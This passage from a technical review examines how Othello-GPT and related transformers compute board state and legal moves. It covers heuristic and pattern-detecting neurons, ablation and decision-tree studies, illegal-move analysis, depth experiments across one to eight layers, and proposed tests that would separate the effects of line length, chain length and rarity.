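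He then worked out which rules applied to a given move and ablated every neuron not tied to those rules, replacing each one's activation with its average. If the catalogue were correct, the remaining neurons should still mark the right discs as flipped. He checked only the cases where a layer changed its estimate of whether a disc had flipped, and compared the results with a baseline in which he ablated every neuron.

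Keeping the catalogued neurons did better than ablating everything only in later layers. Even that improvement isn't a clear success, because so many neurons there matched a rule that the test left much of the layer intact.

Maar had expected the experiment to work. He had confirmed the idea in only two example situations and had run just one of them through the ablation setup. He says his threshold could have been stricter, and he doesn't rule out a bug in the code. He considers the result mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, though he notes that he tested only a very specific set of rules.

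This result is hardly evidence against the A4 rule. Neuron 421 checks for occupied squares and pushes three of them in the same direction, so it doesn't correspond to a capture of any particular length. It also provides only part of the change in a square's colour. A network built from many such neurons would fail Maar's test, because the neurons that match one exact rule would not be enough to flip a disc by themselves. The result is stronger evidence against a set of exact detectors in the early layers, each handling one capture by itself. It also shows that a list of plausible-looking neurons proves little until someone has tested whether they are sufficient.

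### Why refinement might use heuristics

Refinement describes how the network's estimates of the board change from layer to layer, while heuristics describe what the neurons do to those estimates within a layer. The evidence for refinement is fairly strong, but early mistakes and later corrections aren't enough to show that the network uses heuristics. A network that used only exact capture detectors could also refine its board this way, because its detectors would be working from wrong colours in the early layers.

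The A4 neuron is better evidence because it would misfire even if the network's board were perfect. It ignores the colours that decide whether the line contains a capture. On present evidence, the network both refines its board repeatedly and uses heuristics for at least some of the steps. Researchers have traced only one such rule in detail, so it is not yet known how many of the steps are heuristic.

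The order in which information becomes available may explain why training produces such a rule in layer 1. At that point, the network knows almost perfectly which squares are occupied, but not their colours. If layer 0 gets every empty square right, an overall accuracy of 90.8% means that it has the right colour for only about 83% of the discs. An exact test for a capture of two discs needs three correct colours. If the errors were independent, all three would be right only 57% of the time. A test that uses only occupied squares avoids this problem, and the A4 neuron is right about both neighbouring squares in 84% of the cases where it fires. (The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference is large enough to make the point.)

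If this explanation is right, the model uses the heuristic because layer 1 has to work from an unfinished board. Adding layers after layer 1 would give the model more steps in which to correct the guess, but the colours would be no more reliable at layer 1. We would expect a much deeper model to make similar guesses in its early layers and to use tests that depend more on colour in its later layers, where the board is nearly complete.

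## How the eight-layer model finds legal moves

By the end of layer 5, Othello-GPT's activations represent almost the whole board, but the network still has to compute the legal moves. The exact hand-built checker does this with one unit per board pattern, followed by a step that equalises the scores. Researchers have found rough counterparts of both in the trained network.

### Neurons that detect board patterns

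*othello gpt 0*, the replication on a six-by-six board, gives a clear example in neuron 415 of layer 5. Comparing a neuron's input weights with the probe directions shows which facts about the board activate it, and its output weights show which moves it promotes. This neuron's input weights match the facts that F2 is empty, F3 holds the opponent's disc and F4 holds the current player's disc. Its output weights raise the score of F2. Together, the three facts form the bracket of the legality formula for capturing a single disc on F3.

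The full-size model has many neurons of this kind. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Jennifer Lin and colleagues identified neurons in layers 4 to 6 that classify board patterns. They counted a neuron as "on" when its activation exceeded a threshold, and compared this with the true board in 60,000 positions. A neuron could match a group of patterns, as long as they all made the same move legal. Without that condition, a neuron active at every position would count as a perfect detector of "any pattern".

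They rated each neuron by its F1 score, which has nothing to do with the square F1. If TP is the number of positions where the neuron is rightly on, FP where it is wrongly on and FN where it is wrongly off, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

A total of 610 neurons scored above 0.99, a threshold that allows about two mistakes for every hundred correct detections. In layers 4 to 6, 75.2% of the 1,036 board patterns have at least one neuron that scores this high. Lowering the threshold to 0.9, which allows 22 mistakes per hundred correct detections, raises that share to 90.6%.

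The real coverage may be higher, because only 960 of these patterns are for squares where players can move. If the percentages are shares of all 1,036, the neurons cover 81% of those 960 at the strict threshold and 98% at the looser one. Several neurons might also together detect a pattern that none detects alone.

### Why removing one neuron changes little

To test whether the network uses these neurons, the researchers ablated each one in games that contained one of its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the neuron's move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and raised each other square's probability by 0.03 points. With ten legal moves, each should get 10%, so the move typically keeps most of its probability.

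The effect is in the right direction and mostly limited to the right square, but it is small. If each pattern had exactly one neuron, removing that neuron should remove a move that is legal along only one line.

One explanation is that several neurons cover the same pattern, and another is that the move is often legal along several lines. In either case, a step that equalises the scores would hide the loss of a neuron. Even the hand-built checker could lose the unit for one line and still give the same output for a move that captures along that line and two others.

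Layer 7 seems to contain an equalising step. Ablating a pattern neuron there raised the probability of its move by 15 percentage points on average, so these neurons suppress legal moves. Their output weights confirm this, since almost all of them strongly lower the score of the move whose patterns activate the neuron.

The training target, an equal probability for every legal move, may explain this. A move that captures along three lines probably reaches layer 7 with a higher score than one that captures along a single line, and lowering the higher score evens them out. The researchers proposed the training target as the reason but didn't test it. A direct test would check whether layer 7 suppresses a move more strongly when it captures along more lines.

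### Decision trees fitted to neurons

A search for known patterns finds only neurons that match them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* instead starts from the neurons and fits a decision tree to each one. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the board and ends in a predicted activation. The tests can cover what is on each square, which move came last and which discs have just flipped. A path that ends in a high activation is an AND of its test results, so the tree as a whole is an OR of ANDs, like the legality formula.

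The decision trees were trained on 6,000 games and tested at most four conditions on any path. In layer 5, they explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. They did better than a linear regression restricted to a few inputs, which can only add up separate facts. Many of these neurons therefore respond to combinations of facts, as a line test should.

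The researchers then replaced the well-predicted neurons in whole layers, except layer 7, with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average activation, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees evidently capture most of what these neurons contribute on ordinary positions.

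The limit of four questions makes the 45% hard to interpret. To establish a one-disc capture, a tree has to check three squares: the empty one, the captured disc and the disc that closes the line. A two-disc capture takes four questions and a three-disc capture takes five, so no path can fully state any of the 440 patterns, out of 1,036, that capture three or more discs. A neuron with a crude test might therefore get a better tree than one that tests a long line perfectly.

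Trees may also fit poorly because some neurons do several unrelated jobs. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) separates each MLP's work into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then fits trees to the features. In this six-by-six model, 58.1% of the features in layer 0 match a rule with an F1 score above 0.99, compared with 1.8% in layer 5.

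Zhang attributes the earlier trees' limits largely to mixed-meaning neurons. This is plausible for the early layers, where many features represent simple facts such as which move came last, but less convincing for the late layers. If layer 5 consisted of clean line tests that had merely been mixed, separating them should have produced many more exact matches. However, some features may have failed only because the trees were given too few facts to work with. Zhang considers this the main obstacle and estimates that it affects 13–20% of features.

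### Switching off the tests for one line

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that removes all the neurons the trees assign to one pattern. For each of the 60 playable squares, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* uses two three-square patterns, each of which makes the move legal by capturing one disc. One runs diagonally towards the centre and the other runs along a row or column, and both are equally far from the centre. The researchers randomly chose one as the target and the other as the control.

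They set every neuron whose tree responds to the target pattern to zero. They did this in positions from 500 games that contained the target pattern but not the control, and in positions that contained the control but not the target. Neurons that really test the target line should matter much more in the first group. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle four-by-four block:

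| Effect on the move | Target present | Control present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in its score before conversion to a probability | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Average fall in its probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases where it keeps less than 10% of its probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where it keeps less than 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Cases where it keeps less than 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

On the strictest measure, the effect is ten times as large for the target line (0.077 against 0.0076). Over all 60 squares, it is about four times as large (0.058 against 0.015). The results are weaker for the squares around the centre, where lines probably share more neurons.

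The neurons are therefore fairly specific to a line, but removing them usually doesn't remove the move. In about two thirds of the target cases, the move keeps more than 10% of its probability. In one example, the score of D1 falls from 8.6 to 4.0, but it still ranks above the illegal squares, which stay around 2.2.

Redundancy would explain this, since other neurons may test the same line without having trees that show it. The trees might also miss other kinds of mechanisms, such as a test spread over a group of neurons or done partly by attention. The researchers conclude that they have not found all of the prediction mechanisms.

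The experiment's design may also be partly responsible. The filter excludes positions with the other chosen pattern, but apparently not those where a third line makes the same move legal, and in those positions the move should keep its probability. Repeating the experiment with moves that are legal along exactly one line would remove this problem. The researchers could then also ablate neurons that match the target pattern less closely. If the model stopped predicting the move, redundant neurons would have been supporting it, but if the prediction survived, some other mechanism would be more likely.

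After layer 5, the model seems to have only one linear copy of the board for the remaining tests to use, so any redundancy probably lies in the tests themselves. The same study fitted a linear probe after layer 5, removed the probe's directions from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance.

### Cues that an exact checker would not need

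Some neurons, such as neuron 18 in layer 0, respond mainly to how many moves have been played. The move number helps predict which moves are legal, because corners are impossible to reach in the first few moves and more likely to be legal later. Once the board state is known, however, the move number adds no information about whether a move is legal. These neurons may provide an early guess before the model has computed the board state. They might also help the model set the right probabilities, because the number of legal moves changes during the game.

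Researchers can also apply the network's final output step to earlier layers to see which moves each would predict. Legal moves rise gradually in these predictions from layer to layer, with no sharp boundary between rebuilding the board and choosing moves. Among illegal moves, empty squares next to a disc tend to score higher than other squares. An adjacent disc is necessary for a capture but not sufficient, so the network seems to start with a rough set of candidate moves and narrow it down.

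### Illegal moves by type

An illegal move can break the rules in several ways, and each requires a different amount of information to detect. Cao and colleagues sort illegal moves into three types, with finer categories inside the first two:

| Type | Where the disc goes | Why the move is illegal |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | On a square with a disc of either colour | The square isn't empty |
| R2 | On an empty square with no disc next to it | There is nothing to capture |
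| R2 | On an empty square next to the player's own discs only | There is no opposing disc to capture |
| R2 | On an empty square next to an opposing disc | No line ends in the player's own disc |
| R3 | On an empty square where only the opponent could capture | It is the wrong player's turn |

The error types could help diagnose what goes wrong. R1 errors would mean that the network had failed to track which squares were occupied, which is the easiest part of the board to follow. We would expect the last kind of R2 error from the heuristic that promotes a square whenever an opposing disc is next to it. R3 errors would suggest that the network had misidentified whose turn it was, perhaps after a pass.

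Cao and colleagues had the network generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions. At each move, they added up the probability $p_t$ it gave to illegal moves of each type. Their curve for the total reaches 7.1% at move 58, but this is a cumulative figure,

$$1 - \prod_{t' \le t} (1 - p_{t'}),$$

averaged over the games that are still legal. It estimates the chance of an illegal move at any point up to then, not the chance at move 58 itself. Spread evenly over the game, 7.1% comes to only about 0.13% per move. The total also puts a ceiling of about 7% on each separate type.

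The network played an illegal move in 11.5% of the sampled games. The calculated curve is probably lower because it leaves out turns on which a player has to pass, where errors may be more common, and because it drops each game after its first illegal move, so the remaining games tend to be easier.

Most sampled games are therefore entirely legal, but the remaining errors show that the network's complete method, from the move list to the prediction, isn't exact. In the six-by-six replication, *othello gpt 0*, the top prediction was always legal for the first 11 moves and the last one. The worst error rate was 1.4%, at move 27 of 32. Errors in the internal board probably cause some of the illegal predictions, so these rates don't measure the accuracy of the line tests alone.

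Cao and colleagues also tested whether the network's activations show that a move just played was illegal. They replaced one move in a game with an illegal one and trained a linear probe on the activations at that position. With equal numbers of legal and illegal moves, the probe was right 89% of the time. When it also had to identify the type of illegal move, accuracy was 78%, and it did worst on discs placed on occupied squares. The network avoids illegal moves much more reliably than the probe detects them. The training games contain no illegal moves, so training never rewarded the network for recognising one after it was played.

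### Whether separate tests can add up to a rule

If a network had one exact test for each of the 960 usable patterns and no others, we could say either that it had learned Othello's capture rule or that it had memorised 960 facts.

The case for calling the set of tests a rule is that a few lines of code could generate it, by going through every square, direction and number of captured discs and writing down the matching test. A short program can likewise print the gates of a carry-lookahead adder, and hardly anyone would say that the adder uses heuristics. An ordinary loop also runs as a long series of local comparisons on a computer, though the loop is easier to see in the program than in the record of what the processor did.

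The network's design also largely forces it to learn separate tests for different squares. Othello-GPT applies the same weights at every move, but it holds the whole board in one list of numbers, and an MLP can't reuse a test for one square on another. If a transformer instead received the board as 64 positions, one per square, each layer would apply the same MLP weights at every square, so one learned test could work for all of them.

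The argument against using the short code to describe the trained network is that it gives an ideal set of tests rather than the set that training produced. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce prediction errors. Examples involving G1 improve the tests for G1, but nothing makes the same improvement to the tests for B7. The quality of each test depends on the examples that shaped it, so the set can have gaps, false alarms and duplicates. An accurate description of the network has to include these.

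One way to compare the two views is by the length of that description. The gaps would add little to it, since listing which 97 of the 1,036 patterns lack a neuron with an F1 score above 0.9 would take about 460 bits, or 58 characters of text. Irregular tests would add far more. The 610 best pattern neurons work out to about ten per playable square, and each may respond to its own group of patterns with its own strength. If the groups follow no order, the generating code plus its corrections could be longer than a plain list of the neurons.

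But irregularly grouped tests aren't necessarily heuristics. An exact test for a complete board pattern never needs other tests to outweigh it, because the move is legal whenever the pattern is present, whatever is on the rest of the board. If two such tests overlap, their results are consistent, and the network only has to avoid counting the move twice. The A4 neuron, by contrast, gives wrong results that other parts of the network have to correct.

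By this standard, the best pattern neurons are much closer to parts of a rule than the one well-documented neuron that helps to rebuild the board is. Using move numbers and neighbouring discs is closer to a heuristic. The network probably contains both rule parts and heuristics, and it is not known whether it would still find every legal move without the heuristics.

### Coverage, exactness and long lines

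Coverage needs to be broken down by line length. At the strict threshold it is 75.2%, which leaves about 257 patterns without a matching neuron. Since 248 patterns capture four or more discs, the gaps could be almost entirely in long lines, but the figure is equally consistent with gaps scattered at random. Gaps concentrated in long lines would suggest that training had neglected rare patterns, while random gaps would need a different explanation.

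To measure exactness, researchers would need to test positions where the internal board is correct and count missed legal moves as well as illegal ones. The most common measures do neither. The error rate that Li and colleagues use counts only the top prediction, which can always be a move along a short, common line. The probability assigned to illegal moves also fails to count missed moves, so a network that never recognised a six-disc capture could still get a perfect score. The score that Chawla and colleagues use does penalise missed moves, but rare ones hardly affect an average of 0.995.

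A rule and a set of frequency-tuned tests should differ most on long lines. If every square on a line is occupied and each disc is equally likely to be either colour, each extra captured disc halves the chance of the pattern, so a six-disc capture is 32 times rarer than a one-disc capture from the same square. There are also 36 six-disc patterns, against 336 with one disc, so six-disc captures are roughly 300 times rarer overall. Real games differ, since squares may be empty and captures make neighbouring discs the same colour, but the longest lines must still be uncommon in training.

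The experiments so far provide little evidence about these lines. The targeted ablations used only one-disc captures, and the trees couldn't fully describe a capture of three or more discs. A better test would use positions where a move is legal along exactly one line and compare lines with one to six captured discs. Editing the model's internal board, as Lee and colleagues did, could supply the rarest cases. The test should also include near misses, such as six opposing discs followed by an empty square.

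A network with a complete set of exact tests would give a legal move its full share of probability at every line length and reject every near miss. If the tests depend on how often each pattern occurred in training, performance should fall with rarity, and a rare short line should be as hard as an equally rare long one. If length mattered even between equally rare lines, a shortage of serial steps could be the cause, but that would be surprising, because an exact check of a known board needs only two MLP steps at any length.

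## Othello models trained with one to eight layers

If a shortage of layers shapes how Othello-GPT works, models with even fewer layers should fail in ways that reveal their method. Hazineh and colleagues trained several Othello models from scratch, with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. They kept the rest of the architecture the same and trained every model on more than 20 million games of random legal moves.

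The models were tested on 500 validation games, with 59 predictions per game, or 29,500 in all. A prediction counted as correct if the predicted move was legal.

### Five legal-move rates

The smallest model, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time. Four other models did so 98.6%, 99.7%, 99.6% and 99.9% of the time. Hazineh and colleagues don't match these four rates to particular models in their text. They write only that the larger models exceed 99%.

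The rates look close together, but they imply very different numbers of mistakes:

| Legal guesses | Illegal guesses out of 29,500 | Illegal guesses per game | Chance that all 59 guesses in a game are legal, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.9% | 1,505 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 98.6% | 413 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 99.6% | 118 | 0.24 | 79% |
| 99.7% | 89 | 0.18 | 84% |
| 99.9% | 30 | 0.06 | 94% |

The last column is the rate raised to the 59th power. The gap between 99.6% and 99.7% is only about 30 guesses, and rounding could account for nearly all of it.

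Errors are unlikely to be independent or equally common at every move. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) describes an Othello model that also predicts legal moves 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time for the 16th move. Such uneven rates make error-free games rarer than the table suggests, but error-free games become more common if errors cluster in a few difficult games. In the extreme case, the one-layer model's errors could all fall in 5.1% of the games, leaving the other 94.9% error-free.

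The next move in the validation games is always legal, even when the model predicted an illegal one, so the last column also doesn't measure the chance that a model could play a whole legal game by itself.

### One legal guess is enough

A model is scored as correct on a position if its top guess is legal, even if it recognises no other legal move. A model with unreliable tests for captures can therefore score well by choosing squares where several tests agree. For example, suppose its test of a line is right only 70% of the time. If three lines from the same square each seem to contain a capture, and the errors are independent, the move is legal with probability $1 - 0.3^3$, or 97%.

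The training loss is a much stricter measure than whether the model's top guess is legal. Suppose ten moves are legal, and a model gives one a probability of 0.1% instead of 10% and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Its top guess is still legal, but its expected loss is 0.37 above the ideal of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

Other researchers have used stricter measures. Zhang scored the six-by-six model on several of its highest-ranked moves instead of one, and it reached 99.62%. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested whether models could generate two moves at a time. The lowest error rate for GPT-2, an early language model, was 5.2% on synthetic games, compared with the 0.01% Li and colleagues measured for Othello-GPT's single guesses. The two models also differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a model with a nearly perfect score on single guesses can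 still make many mistakes that the score doesn't capture.

### Whether a one-layer model uses its board

A linear probe can recover most of the board even in a one-layer model. Hazineh and colleagues found that its accuracy after layer 0 was similar in models with one, four and eight layers. It was 90.8% in the eight-layer model, though a classifier that ignores flips reaches about 80%. Some heads in the one-layer model with eight heads attended to only one player's moves.

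To test whether the models use their representation of the board, Hazineh and colleagues repeated their board-editing test on pairs of games that differed only in the last move. In the one-layer model, editing the represented board from one game to match the other did not make the move scores match. The researchers conclude that shallow networks represent the board without using it to choose moves.

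This conclusion is probably too strong. Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang's longer report on the same project, *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, notes that edits in the last two layers also had very little effect in the four- and eight-layer models. Those models clearly use the board, since edits in earlier layers change their predictions. The report says edits to the one-layer model probably failed because its only layer is also its last.

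After the last layer, a transformer only rescales its state and takes one weighted sum for each possible move, so no MLP step is left to check the edited board. In the deeper models, edits had the most effect about halfway through. In a one-layer model, that point falls between the attention step and the MLP step, where the experiment didn't edit the activations. The experiment therefore can't show whether the MLP step uses a rough board that the attention step has put together.

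Chiu and colleagues suggest that the one-layer model may succeed by memorisation. It can't be succeeding just by memorising games, because random games soon diverge and almost every validation position will be new. It could have learned general rules that relate earlier moves to likely legal ones, but some of those rules might amount to a crude representation of the board.

The four-layer model with one head per layer responded to edits similarly to the eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, despite having four attention heads in total instead of 64. Hazineh and colleagues therefore suggest that even a very small model can use a linear representation of the board. Either the larger model's heads are highly redundant, or the extra heads help mainly in cases that these measurements don't detect.

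The four-layer model also had to start using its board earlier. Chiu and colleagues found that edits had the most effect about halfway through this model as well, around layer 1 or 2. If its board at that point is as accurate as the eight-layer model's after the same number of layers, two to three squares are still wrong, compared with about one halfway through the eight-layer model. Many of the four-layer model's errors may therefore come from an unfinished board rather than from poor tests of the capture lines.

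### What should fail as layers are removed

Suppose a network checks a capture line by walking along it at one square per layer. To confirm a capture of $k$ discs, it has to examine $k+1$ squares, because it also needs to find the disc that closes the line. Each layer it loses therefore shortens the longest capture it can find by one disc:

| Layers left for the walk | Longest capture found | Board patterns covered | Rough share of captures in play |
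|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 disc | 32% | 63% |
| 3 | 2 discs | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 3 discs | 76% | 96% |
| 5 | 4 discs | 89% | 98.9% |
| 6 | 5 discs | 97% | 99.8% |
| 7 | 6 discs | 100% | 100% |

The last column again assumes full lines and random colours, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows that long captures contribute little to an average.

The legal-move rate would stay high even with a severe cutoff. With two layers left, the network would miss 37% of captures. In a position with five legal moves, each legal along one line, the chance that it would miss all five is only $0.37^5$, or 0.7%, if the capture lengths are independent. The network could therefore find a legal move in more than 99% of such positions without ever recognising a capture of two discs.

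A one-layer model that walked in this way could examine only the neighbouring square, so it couldn't confirm any capture. Choosing a square next to an opponent's disc would sometimes give a legal move, but probably not 95% of the time. The smallest model must therefore check several squares at once or avoid the walk some other way.

If the models instead learn an exact parallel rule, training them with fewer layers should do no harm until the layers can't both rebuild the board and carry out the two MLP steps of the line check. Below that depth, the rule can't be exact, but the legal-move rate may not collapse, because training will find the best approximation that fits. A model with one layer too few for the exact rule might therefore look much like one that uses a good set of heuristics.

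If a model relies on heuristics, its performance should decline gradually with fewer layers, because each layer lost removes some tests and one chance to correct earlier guesses. Accuracy should drop first on rare patterns, whatever their length, because they contribute least to the training loss.

### Long lines and long chains

The length of a captured line is different from the length of a chain of dependent flips. In the opening D3, C3, C4, each move captures a single disc, but the third capture depends on the second and the second on the first. Conversely, a move could capture a line of five discs that have never changed colour, so the capture would not depend on any earlier flips.

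| Method | Longer lines | Longer chains | Effect of removing layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking along a line, one square per layer | Fails beyond a certain length | No effect if the board is correct | The longest capture found gets shorter |
| Exact parallel tests on a board refined layer by layer | No effect if the board is correct | Fails beyond a certain length | The longest chain resolved gets shorter |
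| Heuristics adapted to common positions | Errors rise only if long lines are rarer | Errors rise only if long chains are rarer | Gradual decline, with rare patterns first |

A failure that depends on chain length would resemble the sharp drop in the permutation experiments. Heuristics could also fail on long chains, because an early error can make later tests give wrong results. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would need to compare chains that are equally common and check whether the point of failure moves with the number of layers.

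One way to measure a chain is to give every newly placed disc a level of 0. When a disc flips, its level becomes one more than the highest level among the discs whose colours decided that capture. These must include discs on nearby lines that contain no capture, since the network needs their colours to rule those lines out. In the example, D4 goes from level 0 to level 3.

This count can still overstate the number of serial steps. In the example, the network can infer all three flips at once from the fact that the moves were legal. A useful measure of chain length would have to leave out links that can be inferred this way.

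### What else changes with the number of layers

The smaller models also have fewer parameters. Cao and colleagues give 25.3 million for the eight-layer model. The standard layout has about 3.15 million per layer, so a four-layer model has 12.7 million and a one-layer model has 3.2 million. The number of MLP units falls from 16,384 with eight layers to 2,048 with one. These totals are the same with one attention head or eight.

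A shallower model could therefore score worse because it has less room to store tests, rather than because it has fewer serial steps. The exact line checker has enough room, since its 1,080 units would fit in one layer's MLP if it didn't need two MLP steps in sequence. But rebuilding the board may take many more units.

Widening a shallow model can give it as many parameters as the eight-layer model, but every choice of width also changes something else. A four-layer model needs states of about 724 numbers, a two-layer model 1,024 and a one-layer model about 1,448. With an MLP four times as wide as its state, the one-layer model has about 5,800 MLP units. If its state instead stays at 512 numbers and only the MLP grows, it can have about 23,600. These two one-layer models might fail for different reasons.

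Differences between shallow and deep models could also come from training. A shallow model might not have finished learning when its training ended, and a deep one might have had an unlucky run. For random Othello games, the best possible loss is exactly the average logarithm of the number of legal moves, so an experimenter can see how far each model remains above this value and whether the gap is still closing. Several runs from different random starts would show how much luck matters.

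Long captures are also rare in random play, so few positions in a test set of ordinary games depend on one. If one position in a thousand did, the validation set would have about 30 such positions, and a model could get all of them wrong and still score 99.9%.

### Later comparisons in chess, and an earlier one in Othello

The best later comparison is *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), which trained transformers to output the whole chess position after every move. The input gives each move only as its start and end squares. The output has 75 labels, 64 for the squares and the rest for facts such as whose turn it is and whether castling is still allowed. An exact answer must have all 75 right, so a network can't score well by finding one easy fact.

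The models trained on 10 million human games. Walker and Lyons tested them on new human games and on random legal games cut to the same lengths:

| Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) | Labels right, human games | Exact positions, human games | Exact positions, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 3.1 | 95.8% | 26.7% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 256 | 7.8 | 99.5% | 74.4% | 39.1% |
| 4 | 384 | 18.1 | over 99.9% | 99.86% | 92.5% |
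| 6 | 512 | 36.7 | over 99.9% | 99.96% | 97.4% |

The one-layer model gets nearly 96% of labels right but the whole position right only about a quarter of the time. If its errors were independent and equally common for every label, it would get only 4% of positions exactly right. The actual figure is more than six times as high, so calculations that make these assumptions, including the one for 59 Othello guesses, can be far off.

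Depth and width increase together in this experiment, so the improvement can't be attributed to depth alone. Walker and Lyons also trained three kinds of recurrent model with the same numbers of layers and similar numbers of parameters, which helps separate the effects of depth and width. With two layers, the recurrent models got 75%, 82% and 88% of the random positions exactly right, compared with 39% for the transformer.

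Size therefore can't explain the transformer's poor result at two layers. Unlike transformers, recurrent models can pass an updated state from one move to the next within a layer, so the result is consistent with a shortage of serial steps, though the models also differ in other ways. By six layers the recurrent models' advantage has almost gone, and the transformer's 97.4% falls within their range of 96.6% to 99.0%. The published uncertainty ranges cover the choice of test games but not variation between training runs.

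Accuracy can collapse on games longer than those in training, so a sharp drop doesn't by itself show a depth limit. Human test games average about 69 moves, counting each player's moves separately, while the full random games average about 328. On the random games, the six-layer transformer gets 90% of positions exactly right between moves 80 and 100, 73% between moves 240 and 260, and almost none between moves 400 and 420. Gated DeltaNet, one of the recurrent models, doesn't share the transformer's limit on passing results forward, but it has already fallen to 13% between moves 240 and 260, partly because it makes mistakes in the move counters.

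An older Othello experiment covers the easier case in which the network is given the board. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used convolutional networks, in which each square of a layer receives input from only a small patch of the layer below. Going beyond eight convolutional layers didn't improve their choice of moves. With patches of three by three squares, information travels one square per layer, so seven layers are just enough to look along the longest line. This doesn't show that the networks check lines one square at a time, because two further layers combine information from the entire board, and choosing a good move is a different task from finding all the legal ones.

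### Bypassing part of a trained model

Researchers can also test depth without training new models. In Othello-GPT, the MLP step of layer 7 normally receives everything that the earlier layers have added to the state. When Maar removed most of the middle layers' contribution to this input, the error rate rose from 0.007% to 0.061%.

That is almost nine times as many errors, but still only about one error in 1,600 predictions. If layer 7 had been continuing a walk begun in the middle layers, losing most of their results should have caused far more errors. The last MLP evidently doesn't need most of that input, at least in ordinary positions. This fits the finding that its neurons mainly even out the scores of legal moves.

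The test doesn't show that Othello-GPT could work without its middle layers. Taking their results out of one step's input is much less drastic than removing the layers, since those results can still affect the prediction by other routes. The intact model's error rate is also close to the 0.01% that Li and colleagues measured for the top guess. If Maar used the same kind of measure, a model that no longer predicted many of the legal moves could still have scored well, because only its top guess had to be legal.

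Another way to measure depth is to find the layer by which a model's choice of move is settled. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) did this by disabling attention heads in different layers of a chess model that can imitate players of different strengths. As the requested rating rose from 700 to 2,500, the choice was settled slightly deeper in the network. Even moves that became less likely were settled about a quarter of a layer deeper, so growing confidence in the chosen move doesn't explain the change.

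The same method could be useful in Othello. If the network resolves a chain of flips over several layers, legal moves that depend on long chains should settle in later layers than moves that depend on short ones. Moves along long lines should settle later only if the network processes the line square by square. Comparing moves within one trained model would avoid unequal parameter counts, but it couldn't show what a shallower model would learn.

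### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train three sets of models on the same random games, with one, two, four, eight and sixteen layers:

- models whose layers all have the original width, so that parameters grow with depth;
- models with about 25 million parameters at every depth, so that shallow ones are wider;
- models that apply a single layer's weights repeatedly, so that depth changes while the number of parameters stays at 3.2 million.

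Repeating one layer gives the cleanest comparison of depth. Such a model can't store separate tests for early and late layers, so it has to use the same tests on a rough version of the board and on the finished one. If it still matched an ordinary eight-layer model, many of the ordinary model's duplicate tests would be unnecessary.

The test positions would have to separate the effects of line length, chain length and rarity in training. The single-line positions and near misses that would test the eight-layer model's long lines would also work here, with tighter controls. Chain length, move number and frequency in training should stay similar when line length varies, and line length should stay fixed when chain length varies. Some combinations may be too rare to turn up in random games, so a program would have to search for them.

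Positions after a forfeited turn should form a separate group, because the network may attribute earlier moves to the wrong player there.

The score should compare the probability the model gives the target move with the probability that move would have if all legal moves were equally likely. If an equal share is 10% and the model gives the move 1%, it has nearly missed the move, even if its top guess is legal. The experimenter would also record the probability the model gives to near misses.

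A second version of the test would replace the model's internal board with the correct one before it chooses a move. If this removed the errors on long chains but not those on long lines, the chain errors would have come from rebuilding the board and the line errors from testing the lines. The edit would have to come early enough for the model to use it, which in a one-layer model means between the attention step and the MLP step.

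Changing the rules could also separate testing for legal moves from tracking flips. Chawla and colleagues have built Othello variants with shared moves but different rules, including one that keeps the test for legality and flips fewer discs. An experimenter could train models of every depth on a variant in which a legal move still has to enclose opposing discs but doesn't flip any. The models would have to test the same kinds of line but wouldn't have to resolve chains of flips. If two layers were enough for that game but not for ordinary Othello, the extra layers would be needed for the flips.

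No published Othello study appears to have run such an experiment, with either matched parameters or a repeated layer. Hazineh and colleagues have released their code, so an easier first step would be to retrain their one- to eight-layer models and score them on the separated test positions. The models would still differ in parameter count, but the scores would show whether the errors behind the five legal-move rates correlate with line length, chain length or rarity.
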